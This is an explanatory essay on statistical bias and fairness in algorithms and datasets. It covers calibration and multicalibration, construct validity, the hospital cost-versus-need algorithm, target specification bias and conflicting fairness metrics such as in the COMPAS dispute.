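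The philosopher Benjamin Eva describes an algorithm that scores drivers by their credit rating alone, so old and young drivers with the same rating get the same score. Among drivers with good credit, the accident rate is 2.5% for the old and 3.75% for the young. Among drivers with bad credit, it is 5% for the old and 3.75% for the young. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. As Hu says, this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) reports a similar weakness in its own group-level method, which may overlook people whose preferences differ a lot from those of their group.

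Hedden prefers an intermediate notion, on which calibration protects individuals from unfairness *in virtue of* their group membership. Hu answers that a purely statistical test can't establish why a score is wrong. The algorithm may have combined dozens of Emily's characteristics, so the fact that she is a woman doesn't show that her score is wrong because she is a woman.

If the defender calls the data unbiased only for groups, the claim is about averages. It gives Emily only weak assurance of fair treatment, but it is precise and people can check it, which may be all that somebody describing a dataset needs.

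### Calibrating over many groups

Computer scientists have tried to narrow the gap between groups and individuals by calibrating a model over a great many overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this approach, multicalibration, in 2018. In the version that Roth and Tolbert give, someone lists the reference classes and chooses a tolerance ε, and the model's predictions f must satisfy, for every class S on the list,

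$$\left|\,E[f \mid S] - E[Y \mid S]\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

In words, the average prediction in each class has to be within ε of the share of people who have the outcome.

The developer starts with any model and looks for a class where the average prediction is off by some amount d. The developer then corrects every prediction in the class by d, which reduces the squared error by d² times the class's share of the population. In Hu's table, women are half of the people and their predictions are 12.5 points too high, so lowering them reduces the error by 0.5 × 0.125², or about 0.008. Raising the men's predictions by 12.5 points reduces it by the same amount, and the total falls from 0.16 to 0.144. Correcting one class can throw off the average for another, but the process has to end because each correction reduces the squared error, which can't go below zero.

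The list can be very long, because the data needed grow only with the logarithm of its length, but every class on it must be reasonably common. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which concerns skin cancer detection, notes that the original method checks only groups that someone listed beforehand, and that such methods typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of samples.

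Hu answers that an imperfect algorithm's errors must fall on some groups, so it will remain miscalibrated for them and the reference class problem will persist. For example, after the correction for sex, the prediction for Emily is 67.5%, but the rate is 65% among white women and 70% among 20-year-old white women.

Höltgen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He thinks the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a prediction method that they can expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. He argues from what probabilities are for. Suppose a firm predicts an 80% chance of approval for each of 1,000 users, and every approval is worth the same to it. If the predictions are calibrated over those users, 800 will approve, and the firm can work out its total gain without knowing which 800 they are.

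This seems right for the firm, but each user cares a lot about which group she is in. Höltgen recognises a related limit. When somebody makes only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a breast cancer treatment, it is too much to assume that the predictions will be calibrated for so few decisions.

### Reconciling rival models

Two models can both be calibrated over the same long list of classes and still disagree about many individuals. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use this disagreement to improve the models. Their procedure finds the people for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε and splits them into two sets according to which model's prediction is higher. Within each set, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one model must be wrong about the set's actual rate. The larger set contains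 enough people to measure that rate, and the procedure corrects the faulty model as multicalibration does. It repeats these steps until the models agree about nearly everyone.

Suppose model A predicts 80% for everyone in Hu's table, while model B predicts 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. The models differ by 12.5 points for every person. Of the women, 67.5% turn out to have the outcome, so A's prediction for them is too high and its owner has to lower it. The same check shows that A's prediction for men is too low, and once its owner raises it, the two models agree.

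Both parties should welcome the result, because every correction makes a model more accurate. Suppose neither model starts with a squared error above 0.1. Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing the two within five points of each other for 95% of people, with 95% confidence, would take about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, ignoring constant factors. These figures don't depend on how many characteristics the data include about each person.

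Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. If both parties had started with model A, they would have agreed from the beginning and never discovered the difference between men and women. Outcomes also can't fully determine individual probabilities. In their example, the weather records would look the same whether rain had a 50% chance every day or God had chosen the rainy days at random before the start of time. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) studies a related kind of arbitrariness. A model that learns to predict probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes could have made a different prediction for the same person if its training labels had been different.

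The guarantee also requires both parties to accept the same data or the same sampling method. Höltgen and Williamson's pairs of income models used data from different years, so the owners of two such models would first have to agree on a population.

The models still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who gets no comfort from the models' agreement about 99% of the population. They suggest sending cases like his to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction is more favourable to him, which is practical because such cases are rare.

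Chang and colleagues claim that this procedure solves the reference class problem. They rely on a result by the statistician Philip Dawid, according to which two sets of forecasts that are calibrated in enough classes must be essentially identical. But as Roth and colleagues point out, that result holds only in the limit of endless data, and on any finite dataset the two sets may differ substantially. Roth and Tolbert's claim is more modest and easier to accept. They say that making many predictions at once mitigates the problem, while the problem for a single individual remains. (Tolbert is an author of all three papers.)

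Hu had already argued, in response to the 2023 version, that greater accuracy doesn't make scores mean the same thing. Her view is compatible with Roth and Tolbert's. They show that a model's owner can limit the share of people for whom an equally good model would give a very different answer, and Hu denies that Emily can learn from this what her score means.

### Averages and single users

Whether "unbiased" is undefined for Emily depends on the quantity someone wants to estimate. If it is what will actually happen to her, the quantity is well defined as 1 or 0, but a prediction of 70% will be either 30 points too low or 70 points too high. If it is her probability, we can't compare an estimate with anything definite until someone chooses a class or a body of evidence. If it is the rate among 20-year-old white women with an 8, an estimate can be exactly unbiased, but it is an estimate about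 a group.

Hu's argument is about moving from a group to an individual, so it doesn't affect averages over a stated population. In the evenly split country from the earlier example, 55% of people approve of the model's output, however many other groups they belong to. A developer who has chosen that country as the target and wants a single policy for it can ignore the reference class problem.

A developer who wants to predict one user's values from her demographic group can't ignore the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert describe how this kind of inference leads to stereotyping. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, belonged to the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most attendants but few members were Black. A white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. If she could have observed only his race, her guess might have been statistically reasonable,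 but every attendant wore a uniform, so she should have looked at his clothes. A model would make much the same mistake if it inferred a user's opinion on end-of-life care from her religion after she had explained it in the conversation.

With values, it is often better to ask the person directly. Nobody can observe repeated trials of whether Alice will die this year, but a user can say what she thinks of many answers over many days. Her own record is probably a better guide than the 80% for group X or the 40% for people over 60. But that record is still a reference class. She may like blunt comments on her code but not a blunt account of her diagnosis, so someone has to decide which of her past judgments are relevant.

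## Unbiased as a measure of what?

Besides choosing a population, the company has to choose what the data should measure. Suppose it draws a flawless random sample of adults in the evenly split country and finds that 55% of them approve of the model's output. That is an unbiased estimate of the approval rate. But if the company wanted to know how many people the output would help, it has measured something else, because people may approve of an answer that flatters them or one whose mistakes they can't spot.

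Psychologists and political scientists often face this problem because they study things like intelligence and ideology, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that computer scientists should adopt the social scientists' method, measurement modelling. It starts with a construct, such as socioeconomic status, and represents it with an observable measure, such as income, called an operationalisation. Using income this way requires two assumptions. The first is about how income relates to status, and the simplest version treats them as the same thing. The second, called the error model, is about how recorded income differs from actual income.

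Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that reached their account in a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits. Both payments were real, but it was a mistake to assume that the total for any one-month window equals a monthly wage. Correcting that mistake would make the income figures accurate, but income could still be a poor measure of status.

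### When averaging removes error

Jacobs and Wallach explain error models with a person's height. If h is the true height, the nth measurement is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where ε is the error. The average of many measurements is h plus the average error. With a good ruler, some readings are too high and others too low, so the average error approaches zero as the number of readings grows. If a single reading is typically off by 1 cm, the average of 100 independent readings is typically off by only 0.1 cm.

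Now suppose the heights come from dating websites. Research that Jacobs and Wallach cite found that both men and women overstate their height there, but men do so more often and by a larger amount. If men add 2 cm on average and women add 1 cm, the average over a million profiles will be 2 cm too high for men and 1 cm too high for women, which exaggerates the difference between the sexes by 1 cm. Somebody would have to measure some of the users to find these errors, because nothing in the profiles would reveal them.

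Even with a ruler, someone has to decide what h is. Shoes don't usually count towards a person's height, but they matter to a designer who wants to know whether people will hit their heads on a door frame. For a wheelchair user, sitting height may be more relevant than standing height.

People who test AI systems sometimes hope that averaging will help them too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the idea that, by the law of large numbers, many flawed benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) could together give a good estimate of an ability such as mathematical reasoning. The height equation shows when this would work. The errors tend to cancel if the benchmarks' flaws are unrelated, but if most of the benchmarks contain problems that the models saw in training, those benchmarks will overstate the ability, and so will the average.

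### Evidence that a measure is valid

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, which is roughly the precision of a measure, from construct validity, which they compare to the absence of statistical bias. A reliable measure gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a system that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. But a reliable measure can still be biased. A man who adds 2 cm when he reports his height will probably add the same 2 cm next month.

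Validity is harder to establish because nobody can compare a measure of socioeconomic status with a person's true status. Jacobs and Wallach therefore describe seven kinds of evidence and treat validity as a matter of degree.

| Kind of validity | What a researcher checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | Income gives a chief executive a higher status than a barista |
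| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Income understates the status of an artist with great wealth and low earnings |
| Convergent | Whether the results agree with established measures of the same construct | The teacher Sarah Wysocki got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Whether the results track some other construct too closely | A measure of status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect |
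| Predictive | Whether the results predict related things that the measure leaves out | Height should partly predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Whether the results support interesting hypotheses about the construct | Low income goes with poor health, as theories of status suggest, but wealthy students are an exception |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results | A kitchen counter at the right height for someone standing may be out of reach from a wheelchair |

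Some of these checks are easy to pass for the wrong reason. If several programs use arrests as a proxy for crimes, their scores will probably agree with one another. This looks like convergent validity but only shows that the programs share a flaw.

Other checks depend on judgements that data can't supply. Content validity requires an account of what the construct includes, and people have conflicting accounts of contested constructs such as fairness. Some researchers insist on a single agreed account before they measure anything. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which one they are using, which seems more practical for a construct like helpfulness. Consequential validity requires a view about what sort of world we want to live in. So a developer who wants to show that data are a valid measure of human values has to make some value judgements first.

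Recent work on AI evaluation shows that people often skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that construct validity is especially important for benchmarks of abstract abilities like reasoning, where researchers disagree about what the scores show. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models and concludes that the lack of evidence for validity makes many of them largely useless and misleading. It draws on a proposal that researchers should precisely define a loose idea, such as mathematical ability, before designing a test for it. Preference datasets need such a definition even more, because they usually have no answer key, while mathematics problems have correct answers.

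### Health cost and health need

The best-known example of a bad operationalisation comes from American healthcare. Hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

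The algorithm was meant to measure health need, but its developers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did this well. At the median score, Black patients had medical costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and costs were also similar at other scores. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated within each race, and Obermeyer and colleagues write that by this metric "one could call the algorithm unbiased".

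The algorithm's score was a badly biased measure of health. At the score that qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but it learned from costs, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for this difference, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

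To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients flagged for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the same patients, changing only the label, which is the outcome each algorithm learned to predict. The table shows the 3% of patients that each algorithm scored highest.

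| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The 26.7% isn't directly comparable with the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, while an algorithm has to predict them. But changing only the label nearly doubled the Black share. All three algorithms performed reasonably well on all the outcomes, so someone who checked only overall accuracy would have had little warning of this difference.

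This happened even though the cost data were good. Obermeyer and colleagues describe healthcare costs as "well measured". Even if every bill had been correct and the records had included every patient, the data would still have given a biased estimate of need.

Sources disagree about whether the usual checks would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* says that a conventional validity test would have accepted cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach think cost fails their tests of discriminant validity, because it tracks race in a way that need should not, and predictive validity, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differ in health. They seem right if the construct is need and the tester compares patients by race. A tester who thought the construct was use of care, or who looked only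 at overall correlations, could well have approved cost as a measure.

### Why more data fits the wrong label

Let Y be the quantity that the developer cares about, Y′ the label in the data and D the difference between them, so that Y′ = Y + D. Given a patient's characteristics X, a flexible model that minimises squared error on the labels will, with enough data, approach

$$E[Y' \mid X] = E[Y \mid X] + E[D \mid X]$$

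The first term on the right is the prediction the developer wants. The second is the average error in the labels for patients of that kind. If the errors are random and average zero for every kind of patient, the second term is zero and more data improves the model. If the label systematically understates the needs of some patients, the second term is negative for them. A larger dataset then gives a more precise estimate of the same sum, with the error still included. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that huge datasets don't excuse researchers from thinking about how the data arose.

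Adding more information about each person can make a model's predictions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) illustrates this with two people who have the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on whether people commit crimes, the person living there has probably committed fewer, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that includes the area will correctly predict that this person will be arrested more often in the future, but if the prediction is used as a measure of crime, including the area raises this person's score when it should lower it.

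They prove a general condition for this. Suppose a developer is considering adding an input Z to a model that already uses X, and the model's prediction changes linearly with Z. If, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with the label but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse, then adding Z increases the squared error for the true outcome. Adding Z also increases the error if it has no correlation with the true outcome but still changes the predictions. When the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, extra information generally helps.

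Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 128 measures of current health, and the other used those plus past costs and demographic characteristics, for a total of 150 inputs. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

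### Target specification bias

Cost and illness are different kinds of thing, so the mistake is fairly easy to see once somebody points it out. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a subtler problem that can remain even when the label seems to be exactly what people care about.

In 1995 a team that included Rich Caruana, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana trained a neural network to predict which patients would die. It was good at this. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the one who died a higher risk 86% of the time. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

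Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients. When the team asked them about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Asthmatics with pneumonia often went straight to intensive care and, according to slides by Caruana (2017), often sought treatment sooner. They died less often because they got more care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home.

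Tal sees no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. The records could also have been perfectly representative of the hospital's patients. But they showed who died under the care patients actually received, and the doctors needed to know who would be most likely to die if every patient received the same care. That quantity is counterfactual because it concerns a situation that never occurred.

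Suppose that 20% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients would die with ordinary care, but the hospital gives asthmatics intensive care, which reduces their death rate to 5%. Its records will correctly show death rates of 5% and 10%. The 5% is an unbiased estimate of how many asthmatics die under the hospital's present practice, but it is 15 points too low as an estimate of how many would die with ordinary care. It also makes asthmatics appear to be at lower risk than other patients, when with ordinary care they would be twice as likely to die. More records from the same hospital would make the 5% more precise without revealing the problem, because doctors would go on treating asthmatics differently.

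Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the target variable as decision-makers define it and the variable that the labels represent. He distinguishes it from errors that arise at other stages. A clerk who enters a positive test as negative makes a data acquisition error, and a test that misses a disease produces label bias. Correcting both can still leave target specification bias. This bias can also arise without injustice. Black patients' low costs reflected unequal access to care, but the asthmatics' death rate was low because doctors treated them effectively.

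Tal compares the situation to timekeeping. The official definition of a second refers to a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, and no laboratory can produce one. The scientists who run the world's best clocks therefore don't treat any clock as perfectly accurate. They use theory and experiments to estimate how far each one departs from the definition, and include the uncertainty in their reports. Tal thinks developers should likewise report a model's accuracy relative to the defined target, instead of counting how often its predictions match the labels.

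### Would better labels be enough?

One could object that all of this is ordinary measurement error, which better labels would fix. This is largely true of the health costs. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the same sample and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

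Finding a better label doesn't always take much data, either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, to determine which of the three outcomes was least biased.

But someone first had to choose need as the target. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, because the programme aims partly to save money. The number of chronic conditions is also only a stand-in for need, and it depends on diagnosis. The white patients had 4.94 outpatient visits per year and the Black patients had 4.31, so doctors may have missed more of the Black patients' illnesses. One label can be better than another only as a measure of a particular construct, which supports the relative reading of "unbiased".

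The objection is right about what to call target specification bias, which Tal himself describes as a kind of systematic measurement error, but wrong about how to fix it. If an asthmatic survives after intensive care, no record can show whether she would have survived without it. A trial that gave everyone ordinary care could estimate the death rate for asthmatics as a group, but it would withhold treatment from people who need it. Caruana writes in his slides that it is "not ethical to collect correct data for asthma".

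The alternative is to infer the answer from existing records and assumptions about what causes what. Many different causal models can fit the same dataset, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The correlation between asthma and survival would look the same whether asthma itself protected patients or their doctors' care did. Records of each patient's treatment could help distinguish these explanations, but Caruana's team relied on the doctors' knowledge. Someone also has to decide what to hold equal. Tal notes that it would make little sense to allocate care to asthmatic children according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults, and that patients, doctors and insurers may specify the same target differently.

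Preference data can also have counterfactual targets. An annotator's choice shows which answer she preferred with the knowledge and time she had. If the developer wants to know what she would have preferred after checking the facts, her choice may be a biased measure even if she reported it honestly. The developer can often get a better label here by giving her more time and a reliable source. But the developer still has to decide how much she should know before her preference counts, and collecting more of her choices won't settle that.

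## Can a fairness metric certify that data are unbiased?

After choosing a population and a construct, a developer still needs to check the data, and a fairness metric alone cannot show that they are unbiased. Fairness metrics compare a model's predictions for different groups, for example by checking whether it makes the same share of mistakes about men as about women. Whether a difference between groups, or the lack of one, points to bias depends on how the records relate to the construct.

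### One exam, two explanations

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian divide a decision into three "spaces". For a college admissions office, the construct space contains the qualities it would like to judge, such as an applicant's potential. The observed space contains what it can record, such as test scores. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission or rejection. They call a decision process fair if people who are similar in the construct space get similar outcomes. Nobody can observe the construct space, so the office can't check whether its process is fair without making an assumption.

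They describe two common assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that differences in the records closely match real differences between people. "We're all equal" means that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space, whatever the records show.

Suppose 1,000 applicants from private schools and 1,000 from state schools take an exam meant to show who is ready for a mathematics degree. Of these, 500 private-school applicants and 200 state-school applicants pass. If what you see is what you get, half of the private-school applicants and a fifth of the state-school applicants are ready, and the gap of 30 percentage points is information the college should use. If the groups are equal, 500 applicants from each are ready, and the whole gap is measurement error. In that case, 300 state-school applicants failed even though they were ready, perhaps because the exam covers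 topics that their schools don't teach.

Both explanations predict the same results, so the results don't support one over the other. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, make the more general point that when group membership is linked to a recorded outcome, the data alone can't show how much of the link comes from faulty measurement and how much from an unequal society. The truth may also lie in between, with 350 state-school applicants ready and 150 of them missed. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, think neither extreme is likely in practice and propose a range of intermediate assumptions about how biased the records are.

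Evidence from outside the dataset can help. The college could admit some state-school applicants who failed the exam and look at their degree results. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. But degree results are records too, and someone has to argue that they reflect readiness better than the exam did.

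Evidence can't settle other disagreements, because they are about which construct to use. Friedler and colleagues imagine one college that wants applicants with high achievement now, another that wants high innate potential, and a third that wants admissions to act as a social equaliser. The exam could measure readiness at 18 perfectly and still be a terrible measure of potential at birth. They draw on John Roemer's work on equality of opportunity to suggest that people may disagree because they differ on when in a person's life opportunities should be equal.

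If the college chooses the wrong assumption, it rejects applicants who were ready. If it admits everyone who passed but the groups are in fact equal, it turns away 300 state-school applicants who were ready. If it admits 350 from each group but the exam is accurate, it rejects 150 private-school applicants who were ready and admits 150 state-school applicants who weren't. Friedler and colleagues show more generally that treating people with similar records similarly guarantees fairness only if the records are accurate, and that equalising outcomes between groups guarantees non-discrimination only if the groups are equal.

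### Why the metrics conflict

Now suppose the college trains a model to predict who will pass the exam. Four numbers describe how it performs on a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who pass.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those predicted to pass who do pass.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who pass whom the model predicted would fail.
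- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who fail whom the model predicted would pass.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that they are related by an identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN pass, and the model correctly predicts p(1 − FNR)N of those passes. For each pass it correctly predicts, it wrongly predicts (1 − PPV)/PPV passes. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who fail gives the false positive rate.

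Suppose the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Private schools | State schools |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly predicted to pass | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly predicted to pass | 100 | 40 |
| Applicants who fail | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

When the model predicts that an applicant will pass, it is equally likely to be right for both groups. It also wrongly predicts failure for the same share of the applicants who will pass in each group. But among applicants who will fail, those from private schools are four times as likely to be predicted to pass.

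The college can remove this difference only by creating another. If it raises the false positive rate for state schools to 20% and keeps the FNR at 20%, the PPV for that group falls from 80% to 50%. If it cuts the false positive rate for private schools to 5% and keeps the PPV at 80%, the model will wrongly predict failure for 80% of the private-school applicants who would have passed. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model never wrongly predicts a pass.

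Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants by their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. With those base rates, a program that satisfies Northpointe's standard must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. To equalise the false positive rates without changing the PPV, the program would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

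Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem about scores between 0 and 1. They wanted the scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted people who have the outcome to get the same average score, a, in both groups, and people who don't have it to get the same average score, b. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

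$$p = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1, b is 0 and the fraction is undefined. If the conditions hold only approximately, the base rates must still be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

Neither result assumes that anything is wrong with the data. Even with a flawless random sample and error-free records, a model would still fail at least one of these metrics if the base rates differ and the model makes the usual kinds of errors. So a failure doesn't show that the data are biased.

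### Re-arrest and reoffending

Passing a fairness metric doesn't show that the data are unbiased. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS's documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, but a court wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem and cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably had.

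Suppose 500 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000 released defendants, but the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. If they arrest nobody by mistake, the records will contain 400 and 200 re-arrests. A model that predicted every arrest correctly would have no false positives, no false negatives and perfect calibration in both groups, so it would pass every test that compares its predictions with the records. But it would miss 20% of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 60% in the other.

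Error rates, PPV and calibration all treat the label as the correct answer, so they can only assess predictions of whatever the label measures. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, say that practitioners often respond by predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to this kind of error. These arrests may well be a better label, but fairness metrics can't provide the evidence for that.

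In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell classify fairness metrics by whether they have this limitation. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that predicted every label correctly would always satisfy it. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, they count 13 as bias preserving, including two that such a model would satisfy only if it could predict without explicitly using a protected characteristic like race or sex. They call the others "bias transforming". The best-known of these is demographic parity, which requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group. If 50% of one group and 20% of another passed an exam, a model that predicted every result correctly would give favourable predictions to those same shares, and so violate demographic parity.

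The impossibility theorems, which show that fairness metrics conflict, make an exception for perfect predictors. Wachter and colleagues therefore view the choice among bias-preserving metrics as deciding only how to distribute a model's mistakes, while taking the labels as given.

Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that predicted English pupils' A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic had made exams impossible. It relied partly on each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with weak results could get a lower grade than she deserved. After an outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues say this fixed the technical fault but not the inequalities that had led some schools to do badly. They argue that European Union law aims to reduce such inequalities, and that developers should therefore prefer bias-transforming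 metrics for decisions about people.

The name "bias preserving" can mislead, because if the college's exam is accurate, a metric that preserves the gap in its results preserves a real difference between the groups. Wachter and colleagues use "social bias" for any systematic preference for making favourable decisions about one group, and they concede that a reader who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality could reject their argument.

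Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, but Weerts and colleagues point out that satisfying it doesn't guarantee a truer picture of reality. Suppose the groups really are equally ready and the college admits 500 applicants from each. From the state schools it takes the 200 who passed and, with no other information to use, a random 300 of the 800 who failed. Only about 113 of those 300 will be ready. The college will have satisfied demographic parity exactly while turning away about 187 state-school applicants who were ready, because the metric doesn't identify whom the exam misjudged.

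### Are these disputes about values?

Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people have conflicting accounts of what it is. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values, although the dispute appeared to be about statistics. Northpointe's standard requires a high-risk label to mean the same thing for Black and white defendants, while ProPublica's requires the two groups to have comparable error rates. Both sides could accept every number in the dataset and still disagree about whether the program was fair. Jacobs and Wallach object to conducting this argument in mathematics because doing so hides the choice between standards from the people it will affect most.

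They would say the same about the proposal to judge fairness person by person, by treating similar people similarly. People can accept this principle and still disagree about who counts as similar. Two applicants with the same exam mark are similar if the construct is readiness, but perhaps not if it is potential and only one of them had a good teacher.

This explains a lot of the COMPAS dispute, though probably not all of it. Yeom and Tschantz show that people with the same values can prefer different metrics because they disagree about facts. Suppose everyone at the college agrees that the gap between the groups' predicted pass rates must not be larger than the gap in their actual readiness. The model predicts that 50% of private-school applicants and 20% of state-school applicants will pass, a gap of 30 points. Someone who trusts the exam will find this gap acceptable, and Yeom and Tschantz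 argue that such a person has reason to ask for equal error rates. Someone who thinks the groups are equally ready will object to any gap, and so has reason to ask for demographic parity. Investigating the exam might lead these two people to agree without either changing their values.

### The case for accurate estimates

Corbett-Davies and Goel would give most of these metrics a much smaller role. They think decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Even when they do this well, error rates can be expected to differ between groups, because the rates depend partly on how many people in each group are far from the threshold and so easy to classify. Trying to equalise the rates can harm the people it is meant to protect. Ignoring a protected characteristic can also be unfair. Women are typically less likely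 to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex will exaggerate women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men.

Brian Hedden argues for a similar view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines that each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply.

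| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the labels | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm makes the best possible predictions from these labels and doesn't use the rooms, so it can hardly be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which Hedden thinks may be necessary for fairness.

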